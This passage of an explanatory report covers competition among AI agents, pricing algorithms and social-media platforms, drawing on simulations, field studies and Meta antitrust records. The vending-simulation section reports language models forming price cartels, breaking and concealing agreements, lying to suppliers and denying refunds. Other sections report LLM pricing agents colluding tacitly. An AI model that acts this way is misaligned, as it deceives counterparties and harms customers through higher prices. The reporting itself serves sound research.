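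Forty-four purchases is a lot for someone buying musical instruments, but not for someone ordering food. The formula gives a number that is always enough, but users may benefit much sooner. In one simulation with 16 platforms, the guarantee required 1,465 interactions, while users were benefiting by 128. But some delay is unavoidable with this type of agent. Suppose there are 20 platforms, the user's original one is worth 0.5, one other is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing, and all claim the maximum. Zheng and colleagues' result implies that, at η = 1, the user gets at most 0.15 per interaction over the first ten.

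Agents could learn faster by sharing their records. Hong and colleagues tested this with their 12 simulated users. Over the first 50 requests, exaggerating platforms took 39% of first places when all users shared one set of records, 57% when each user had separate records and 73% when there were no records. The advantage of sharing had almost disappeared after 200 requests, or about 17 per user. Shared records would also need protection against false reviews, which the experiment did not include.

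### Results in simulated markets

Zheng and colleagues also simulated platforms that learned by trial and error how much to exaggerate. In an artificial market with 16 platforms whose items differed widely, users without records ended up 0.039 worse off than on their original platform, on the scale from 0 to 1. Users with records ended up 0.048 better off, though about a third of them were still worse off.

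In a market built from Amazon data on musical instruments, records reduced users' average loss relative to their original platform from 0.014 to 0.008. The uncertainty range for the 0.008 loss runs from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.0004, so this result does not quite establish that users were harmed.

In the Amazon market, users would have been 0.007 worse off than on their original platform even if every claim had been accurate, so exaggeration was not the main problem. The platforms' best offers differed little in value, and users lost more from the randomness in the agent's choices than they gained from the wider selection. When the researchers made the agent's choices less random, by lowering ν from 0.1 to 0.03, the average result became slightly positive, but it was again too uncertain to establish a gain.

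The result also depends on how the researchers estimate an item's value. The figures above use the similarity between a product's description and the user's request. In the small sample of real ratings that Zheng and colleagues could check, this similarity did not predict higher ratings. When they estimated value from customer ratings instead, users with records gained 0.009 over their original platform, and the uncertainty range excluded zero. However, these value estimates were no more accurate than ones that ignored how individual tastes interact with products. Records helped under both measures, but neither can show whether real shoppers would gain from letting platforms compete for them.

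### Other ways to win an agent's choice

Sellers can also write their product pages to suit the language models that recommend products, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested this practice on skincare recommendations by three commercial models. When all products had the same specifications, the models always recommended the well-known brands. Authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, could let lesser-known brands overcome this preference, and was worth as much as 0.17 points in a product's customer rating.

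The advantage nearly vanished when every brand used the same method to optimise its text. A brand's payoff on Chu and Hou's measure fell from 0.802 to 0.007, while brands that did not use the method received no recommendations. Brands therefore have the two motives of a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each gains by being the only one to optimise and gets no recommendations if it is the only one that does not. The buyer gets no better product in either case and may face more false claims.

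Such markets carry risks besides misleading claims. Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation that Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, lets customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents and place orders. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers only when the search returned ideal results, and they did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

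A business selling to agents that favor early offers would do better to invest in speed than in quality. Records of sellers' past claims would not correct this, because an early offer can be honest. The agent would have to wait for several offers before comparing them. Customers or the companies that build their agents could require this without knowing anything about the sellers.

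## Pricing algorithms: price wars and collusion

Two shops selling the same product may start a price war, undercutting each other until neither makes a profit. They may also collude, even without communicating. Pricing software can produce either outcome, and researchers have studied such software in simulated markets and at real petrol stations.

### Why patient sellers may not undercut

Suppose n firms sell identical products and together earn 100 a week at the monopoly price, the price that maximises their joint profit. Each earns 100/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost 100 that week, but its rivals then drop their prices to cost, and it earns nothing from then on. With a discount factor of δ, staying at the high price is worth (100/n)/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if

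(100/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold discount factor is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. If five firms have a discount factor of 0.9, each expects 200 from keeping the price high and 100 from undercutting. At 0.7, keeping the price high is worth only 67, so each would rather undercut.

Patience made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where tagging a rival removed it from play. But a seller that loses customers to a price cut stays in the market and can cut its own price the next day, so patience gives both sellers a reason to avoid a price war.

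The formula shows only that collusion can last. Charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, and the formula doesn't explain how rivals would settle on high prices without talking to each other.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs could learn to collude by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly set prices for slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm cared only about the current period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price in this market. The monopoly price is about 1.92.

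Because the products differ, a firm that undercuts its rival doesn't win every customer. In a market with 100 potential customers, each firm earns a profit of 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price can earn at most about 41.2 for one period. If both firms then charge the competitive price forever, collusion holds when the discount factor δ is at least (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95.

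Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. The table had a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could choose next. After each period, the program updated only the cell it had just used. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, and did so less often as training went on. The programs had no instructions to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market.

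Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits. The average gain was between 70% and 90% at every setting for learning speed and exploration that they tried, and 85% in the version they studied most closely.

High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers made one program undercut for a single period and let the other respond as it had learned to. When both had settled on a price of 1.78, the undercut program responded by lowering its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced price cut lowered the undercutter's discounted profits by 3–4% on average, and more than 95% of these cuts were unprofitable.

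The programs learned to punish an undercut briefly and then resume cooperation, and never adopted the permanent price war that the formula assumes. Each still occasionally chose a random price during training, so a permanent punishment would have trapped both at low prices after the first accidental undercut.

### Slow training and costly exploration

In the middle of the range of settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would take about eight years if they changed their prices every five minutes. Exploring with random prices usually earns less than charging the best price, and it also makes it harder for the rival to learn.

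*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. At a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 periods away counts for 0.6% of its full value, so a firm that discounts this way would care very little about what its program learned after 850,000 periods. A real company would discount far less over a five-minute period, but Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning works less well when the discount factor is very close to 1.

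Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that companies could train their software in simulations before using it. To test the second point, they paired trained programs with new opponents. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

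*Artificial Collusion* also objects that these experiments commit both competitors to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues accept that rivals with different kinds of software might find it harder to coordinate. Both objections matter less for language models, because they can set prices without training in the market and many companies can buy them from the same developer.

### Language models and the wording of the prompt

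In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages and did not know that their competitor was a computer.

In both versions of the prompt, the researchers told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In one, they added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times, with 300 periods per run.

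Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The profit-focused prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents given the profit-focused prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from what the prompt emphasised, not from new information. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods of some later tests, alongside the prompt that mentions undercutting.

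| Agents or benchmark | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| The same, told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused prompt (2026) | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect on collusion, though it should have made collusion harder. The instruction may have been too vague to affect the agents' choices, since it gave no discount factor. It also made them write about price wars more often, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

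GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting prompt, but earned slightly less. Two sellers that always charged 1.79 would each earn about 32.5, so GPT-5.2's prices must have varied considerably between runs, between sellers or over time.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in completed runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The text of an agent's plans therefore affects its prices, but the effect is small. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

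The agents also punished price cuts much more weakly than the Q-learning programs did. After a competitor lowered its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit-focused prompt lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and one with the other prompt by about 0.002. These figures describe ordinary price changes, not forced undercuts, but such small responses would hardly deter a rival. When agents with different prompts competed, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Some of the high prices may therefore reflect missed opportunities to undercut, which Calvano and colleagues distinguish from genuine collusion, although customers pay more in either case.

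A company might not realise that its software behaves this way. In 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said no.

### Rival vending businesses

Agents that exchange messages can agree on prices openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines at the same location. They choose their stock, negotiate with suppliers, set prices and can email one another. Each model's goal is to have as much money as possible at the end of a simulated year, so a price agreement or a lie reduces its final balance only if it loses business as a result.

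The July 2026 test put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in competition. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to win customers from its two rivals. The price cut was aggressive towards Sol's competitors, but it meant that Sol's customers paid slightly less.

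Opus 5 broke the most agreements, 11 compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. It hid one breach from its partner, Kimi K3, for a week. It also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, and falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The number of broken agreements also depends on how many each model made, so it doesn't show how often a model was dishonest.

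Earlier Claude models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in Arena, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs, quoted by Inc., also found that it had deceived other players.
- Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it as better aligned but worse at making money.
- Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

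Models can sometimes win without these behaviours. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). This account comes from OpenAI's chief executive, who was citing Andon Labs' results for his own company's model.

Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misbehaviour is more pronounced in Arena than when a model runs a business alone, and attributes this to the combination of competition, a way to communicate and weak oversight. It also notes that the models knew they were in a simulation, so their behaviour is a less certain guide to how they would run a real business. Running the same models with a rule against price agreements, or a score that deducts money for them, would show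 how much of the misbehaviour comes from the instructions. The effect could be large, given how far a few words moved prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Companies rarely disclose when they start using pricing software, so field researchers have to infer it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing patterns that suggested a switch to an algorithm. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software became widespread.

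Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software in response to changes in its profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from decisions made at its brand's headquarters. Those decisions should depend little on conditions at any one station, although a brand that buys pricing software may change other things at the same time.

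The 2020 version of the study, a working paper by Assad and co-authors, reports these changes in margins:

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Stations with competitors nearby, on average | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. This matters because software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too. A later version of the study, quoted by Harrington (2024), found the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted the software. These are changes in the margin, not the price at the pump. A 28% rise would add a little over 2 cents to a margin of 8 cents a litre.

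The pattern fits the theory, since one program cannot sustain a high price if its rival keeps undercutting it. But it doesn't show that the programs learned to collude by themselves. Harrington notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier might charge more because of how the supplier designed its product, even if their programs learned nothing from each other through trial and error. The researchers also had no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company.

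More recent field evidence is broader but less informative about rivalry. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing, and that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had increased more than tenfold since 2010. Collusion could explain the faster markup growth, but so could charging different customers different prices, or successful companies adopting the technology sooner. Companies including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu now use generative AI to help set prices. The German study covers an earlier generation of software, so it cannot show what happens when generative AI tools compete.

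### When price wars become more likely

Q-learning programs collude less when they give less weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. The limited list of prices could account for up to about 12 points of the remaining 16%. Programs that could not remember the previous period's prices also charged close to the competitive level, since they could not recognise and punish an undercut.

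More competitors also weaken collusion, partly for reasons outside the formula. The profit gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. In theory, even 20 firms with identical products could sustain the monopoly price at a discount factor of 0.95. Larger groups of programs probably did worse because each program had much more to learn. Its table grew from 3,375 cells with two sellers to over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. With three sellers, the gain rose to about 75% when the programs had more time to explore.

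Changing conditions can make a truce harder to learn or enforce:

| Change to the market with two sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One seller's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

With random entry and exit, punishments were mild and undercutting was often profitable. But none of these changes reduced profits to the competitive level, so an unstable market does not necessarily prevent collusion.

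Messages make it easier for sellers to agree on a price, but they don't enforce the agreement. Sol got its rivals to accept a minimum price with a single proposal, then gained by undercutting it. A simulated year also has a known end date, which removes some of the deterrent. Nobody can punish an undercut on the last day, so fully rational sellers would undercut then. Expecting this, they would also undercut the day before, and so on back to the first day. Two neighbouring petrol stations, by contrast, expect to compete again tomorrow.

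## Experiments on live social media feeds

Social media companies don't publish what each user's feed contains, so competition between them is harder to observe than competition between petrol stations, which display their prices. Researchers have to collect feeds from users' own devices, change them there, or wait for a service to break down.

The argument that competition between platforms harms users depends on two separate claims, and experiments on live feeds bear on both. The first is that ranking by engagement favours material that users would not choose on reflection. Otherwise, platforms that compete for engagement are competing to please people. The second is that platforms take attention from one another, since a rival otherwise gives a platform little reason to make its feed more absorbing.

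### What Twitter's ranking added

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared people's usual, engagement-ranked Twitter feeds with chronological feeds from the accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). They recruited 806 users in the United States, who could take part up to four times. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's usual feed, and the researchers downloaded the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it already reflects whom people choose to follow.

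The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
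| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed slightly more overall but liked its political tweets less, which suggests that its selection of tweets on other subjects was better. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the service for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed testing whether reported satisfaction rises along with engagement. The ranked feed narrowly passed this test overall but failed it for political tweets.

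Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much that person wanted to see them. The reordered feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People's considered choices can therefore be one-sided too. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and people did not see more tweets from their own side.

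The audit captures the feeds at one moment. If users had already learned that anger gets attention, the chronological feed would also contain angrier tweets, and the comparison would understate the effect of ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A reaction to a single tweet also does not show a lasting change of opinion. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

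### Hiding toxic posts, or the ranking itself

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) measured what people do, rather than what they say they want in ratings, when software removes toxic content, meaning content that is rude, disrespectful or hostile. One of the researchers wrote in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that the team asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic content from a randomly chosen group.

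Those users spent less time on the three platforms, viewed less content and saw fewer advertisements. Their own content became less toxic. They also spent more time on social media platforms where the extension hid nothing. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content arouses curiosity, which increases engagement.

A platform that earns money from advertising therefore has a reason to leave toxic content in the feed. The fall in use does not show whether users were better or worse off, because people may leave a feed sooner when it bores them or when nothing provokes them into staying. Because the extension acted on feeds that the platforms had already ranked, the experiment measures the demand for toxic content and cannot show how much of it the ranking had promoted.

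The move to other platforms is the result most relevant to competition. Users shifted some of their time elsewhere even though the extension removed toxic content from three large services at once. If only one platform removed it, its users would have more unfiltered alternatives, so that platform would probably lose more of their time.

In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly selected posts for a randomly chosen group of users. These users' exposure to toxic content, mainly hateful posts about minority groups, fell by 27%, and their use of the platform fell by 35%.

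If the 27% refers to the number of toxic posts people saw, exposure fell by less than use, which fell by 35%. Each hour on the app would then have contained about 12% more toxic content than before (0.73/0.65 = 1.12), and the ranking would have raised exposure mainly by keeping people on the app. If the 27% refers to the share of toxic posts in the feed, the ranking had been showing them more often than random selection would. A random feed is also worse in other ways, so the loss of toxic posts alone does not explain the 35% fall in use.

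### Blocking one app

In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) blocked an app on people's phones to find out where their attention went instead. His main experiment, in spring 2021, involved 374 people with Android phones, nearly all from university participant pools. Parental-control software recorded their phone use for a week, then blocked Instagram for 124 of them and YouTube for 127, for one or two weeks. The other 123 kept both apps. Participants learned of the block two hours before it began. They could still use the blocked service on a computer, but that use rose only slightly.

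Blocking Instagram cut its use by about 23 minutes a day per person. Time on other social apps rose by 4.2 minutes, and total phone time fell by about 16. Roughly 18% of the lost Instagram time therefore went to other social apps, while most of it was spent off the phone. Blocking YouTube cut its use by about 44 minutes. Time on social apps rose by 4.0 minutes, time on other entertainment apps did not rise measurably, and total phone time fell by 51 minutes.

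These shares are rough estimates based on average minutes in the main experiment and a smaller earlier one, and the uncertainty range for each gain in social apps includes zero. Aridor puts more weight on estimates that depend less on the heaviest users. In those estimates, time in other social apps rose by 22.7% when he blocked Instagram and by 15.1% when he blocked YouTube, and both increases are statistically significant. These are percentages of the time people already spent in those other apps, not of the time they lost on the blocked one.

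Participants without YouTube also spent more time on apps they had installed during the block, which suggests that the best replacement wasn't obvious to them. In the published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (2025), Aridor concludes that people moved to several kinds of app and, to a substantial extent, to activities away from screens.

Participants who lost Instagram still had friends on it, so the group had less reason to move to another app. Aridor therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on what would happen if everyone lost Instagram for a long time.

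### When everyone lost access at once

On October 4, 2021, a faulty maintenance command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026) compared device use during the outage with use during the same hours in surrounding weeks, in a chapter of *User Behavior in Digital Markets* written with Dominik Rehse. The tracking data covered 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain, all of whom used at least one Meta service.

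The table sets these results beside Aridor's. Both columns are percentages of the time that people lost on the unavailable services.

| Services unavailable | Gained by other social media apps | Fall in total phone or device time |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, blocked by Aridor | 18% | 72% |
| YouTube, blocked by Aridor | 9% | 116% |
| Meta's services, US | 7% | 132% |
| Meta's services, US, second three hours only | 12% | 69% |
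| Meta's services, Spain | 11% | 37% |

By these estimates, between 82% and 93% of the lost time moved off social media. Neither study counts YouTube or messaging as social media, and 6% of the lost time in the United States and 12% in Spain went to messaging apps.

A figure above 100% means that people also cut their use of other apps. Valet suggests that notifications from Meta's apps bring people to their devices, so other activity falls too when the notifications stop. But the outage left no unaffected group of Meta users for comparison, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else that kept Americans off their devices that Monday. In the first three hours, device time in the United States fell by two minutes for every minute of Meta use lost. Later, people moved more time to other apps, perhaps after they had given up waiting.

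The figure for Spain is lower partly because of which apps people lost. Among Spaniards who mainly used WhatsApp, device time fell by only about 12% of the lost time, since many turned to other messaging and calling apps. Among those who mainly used Facebook, it fell by 51% of the lost time, which is a better guide to competition between feeds.

Nearly all the switching to other social media came from people who had used such apps in the previous four weeks. In the United States, they moved 7.8% of their lost time to those apps, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. In Spain, the figures were 13.5% and 0.1%. Americans under 35 moved 16% of their lost time to other social media, compared with 2% for older Americans.

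Valet also reports a lasting effect among the third of users who had relied most on Meta. Their share of device time on Meta's services was down about 1.4 percentage points relative to the lightest third in the first week after the outage, and over 3.9 points in the fourth. A six-hour outage seems unlikely to cause an effect that grows for a month. Some people will have been in the heaviest third only because of a few unusual weeks, and their use would have fallen anyway.

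### Payments, bans and other outages

*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in the US government's antitrust case against Meta, describes another experiment. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and recorded their app use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a random group $4 for every hour by which they cut their use of Facebook or Instagram, and paid the others a fixed amount. The group paid to cut back reduced their use by about two-thirds.

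YouTube received the largest share of the freed time in both cases, not counting web browsers. But people already spent a lot of time on YouTube and might have spent any free hour there. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of the person's time. An app that used to take 5% of someone's time and received 10% of the freed time would have a ratio of 2.

| App | Ratio when people used Facebook less | Ratio when people used Instagram less |
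|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The ratios show which apps are the closest substitutes, but not how much of the freed time stayed in social media. The closest substitute for Facebook was Instagram, which Meta also owns, so Meta would lose nothing to a rival when people move between the two.

Other cases show what happened when a competitor of Meta disappeared:

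| Event | Change in time on Meta's apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube offline for 90 minutes, 2018 | Facebook +7% |
| TikTok banned in India from 2020, after nine months | Facebook +60%, Instagram +150% |
| TikTok offline in the US for half a day, January 2025 | Facebook +10–12%, Instagram +58–72% |

List compared India with a weighted average of countries where use of Meta's apps had previously followed the same pattern. In the comparison group, Facebook use did not change over the nine months and Instagram use rose by about 25%. The ban therefore seems to have roughly doubled Instagram use in India. Companies may also have changed their apps during those nine months, so this estimate may include more than users' own switching.

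Such increases show that the apps compete, but they do not measure how much of the freed time moved to another app. If people had spent 60 minutes a day on TikTok and 10 on Instagram, and a TikTok ban doubled their Instagram use, the extra 10 minutes would account for only a sixth of the freed time.

The two analyses of the 2021 outage also disagree about YouTube, though both found that TikTok gained use. Meta's experts found that YouTube received the second-largest share of the extra use, after TikTok. Valet estimates that YouTube use in the United States fell by about 0.06 minutes for each minute of Meta use lost.

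### How fixed attention is, and how easily it moves

In Ichihashi and Kim's attention model, competition does the most harm when users have a fixed amount of attention to divide. The share of time that moves to a rival when one platform disappears is a way to check this. With two platforms and the functions used earlier, a user with a capacity of 1.0 spends 0.5 on each. If one vanished and the other kept its design, the user would spend 0.86 on the one that remained. That platform would gain 0.36, or 71% of the lost time, and the rest would leave both. The same calculation at other capacities gives:

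| Attention capacity A | Time lost | Gained by the remaining platform | Share that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 71% |
| 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

Below the same capacity, 0.81, a second platform leaves the user worse off than a monopoly does. In this example, adding a rival therefore harms the user only if all the time freed by one platform's disappearance would go to the other. The measured shares for social media are between 7% and 18%. Even if every other use of a device counts as a rival, the share in Spain was about 63%, so total attention in these studies was not fixed.

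This weakens the argument that users would be better off with a single platform. It has much less effect on the claim that competing platforms make their services more addictive than a common owner would, since that claim holds in the model over a much wider range of capacities.

The short experiments probably understate how much attention would move in the long run, because people who expect a service to return have little reason to commit to a replacement. In India, Facebook use was up just over 20% two weeks after the ban and 60% after nine months.

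The model also depends on how much attention moves when a platform changes its design slightly, and removing an app is a poor test of that. Facebook users who were given a version without advertisements spent only 7% more time on it, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A new competitor had a larger effect. In 2021, Meta estimated that people who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17–26% less because of it. The toxicity experiment is closest to the model, because the researchers changed the content of some feeds and saw time move to others. Valet found that attention moves easily only between apps people already use. The pressure to take time from rivals should therefore be strongest where people have several such apps on their phones.

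### The missing response of the algorithm

None of these studies measures how a platform changes its ranking when the amount of competition changes. Milli, Kalra, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and their colleagues examined or altered feeds while the set of competitors stayed the same. Aridor and List changed what a few hundred or a few thousand people used, too few to give a company with billions of users a reason to redesign its product. An outage affects everyone but ends before engineers could change a ranking in response.

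A national ban lasts long enough to study, but it affects the whole market at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other events in that country. Researchers would also need records of what people's feeds contained before the ban. The Indian evidence covers time spent on Meta's apps but not what those apps recommended. A better test would repeat the Twitter audit in several countries, before and after a rival entered or left some of them.

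Meta's reaction to TikTok is the nearest case here. Meta launched Reels, a feed in which an algorithm selects short videos by strangers, to stop its users from leaving for TikTok. Reels carries fewer advertisements, so Meta accepted lower advertising revenue at first. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Americans now spend most of their Instagram time on Reels and 7% on posts from friends. When Meta gave Reels to only some users, they spent less time on their ordinary Instagram feed than users without it.

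A rival's entry can thus lead a platform to change what it recommends, at great expense. But better phones and faster mobile data also favoured video in those years, and there is no similar market without TikTok for comparison. Time spent on Reels also doesn't show whether Meta made its apps more addictive or just better, since people would watch more in either case.

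## Court records on rivalry between platforms

Lawsuits against Meta and other platforms have made internal documents public, including emails in which executives discuss their competitors. These records help explain why Meta rebuilt its apps around short videos after TikTok arrived. However, they are not a fair sample of what the companies discussed, because lawyers chose them to win a case.

### What each side wanted to prove

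The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces antitrust law, sued Meta in 2020, alleging that it had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's best defence was to show that it had strong competitors, so documents in which its executives worried about TikTok helped its case. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that Meta also called witnesses from TikTok, Reddit, X and Pinterest to testify that their platforms compete with it for users' time. The judge doubted that one of the FTC's experts, Scott Hemphill, could weigh the evidence objectively, because Hemphill had urged the agency to investigate Meta before it hired him.

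In the 2026 trials over harm to young users, the plaintiffs looked for signs that the companies knew their designs were harmful. When one of these trials opened in August, a lawyer for Meta argued that the states suing the company had taken statements and studies out of context, according to NPR's *The child safety trial against Meta kicks off in federal court* (2026).

No party in these cases had much to gain from showing that competition made the apps worse. The FTC argued that Meta faced too little competition, while Meta argued that it faced plenty and that users benefited. The young plaintiffs had to prove that the companies were at fault, regardless of pressure from rivals. If the records contain little evidence that rivalry harms users, this may be partly because the lawyers were not looking for it.

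### How the apps became alike

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. Judge James Boasberg found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube now have nearly identical main features. On all four, people spend most of their time watching videos that an algorithm recommends, and they can send those videos to friends.

Friends' posts used to fill Facebook and Instagram. The table shows figures from the ruling, most of which come from Meta's records of Americans' use in January 2025. In those records, friends' posts make up 25% of Facebook's main feed. The lower figure in the table comes from trial evidence. The 25% figure may be higher because it includes posts that friends reshared.

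| Measure | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of the main feed | under 15% | 5% |
| Friends' share of time, compared with early 2023 | down by almost a quarter | down by more than a third |
| Share of time spent on Reels, compared with early 2023 | more than doubled | more than tripled |

TikTok came to the United States in 2018 with a feed of short videos, mostly by strangers. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and the judge found that it had copied TikTok. YouTube launched its own version, Shorts, in the United States in March 2021. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products are "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable", although it may have had its own reasons for stressing this to a regulator.

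TikTok borrowed from Meta in turn. It encourages users to import their Facebook and Instagram friend lists and lets them send messages. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the two apps had "met in the middle". Copying can intensify rivalry, because people can move more easily between apps that offer the same features.

Several internal documents describe the threat from TikTok:

- In 2019, Meta attributed almost a quarter of Instagram's loss of user time over the previous year to TikTok.
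- A document for Meta's board put use of its apps in the first half of 2020 at 5% below expectations, partly because of TikTok. Meta expected TikTok's growth to cost it $3 billion in advertising revenue.
- A TikTok document called Reels Meta's "competitive response", aimed particularly at winning back young adults' time.

Meta's 2019 estimate predates the lawsuit, so its staff are unlikely to have written it for the trial. It is better evidence of what Meta believed than the testimony executives gave six years later, when they had reason to help Meta win the case.

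### Whether the apps improved

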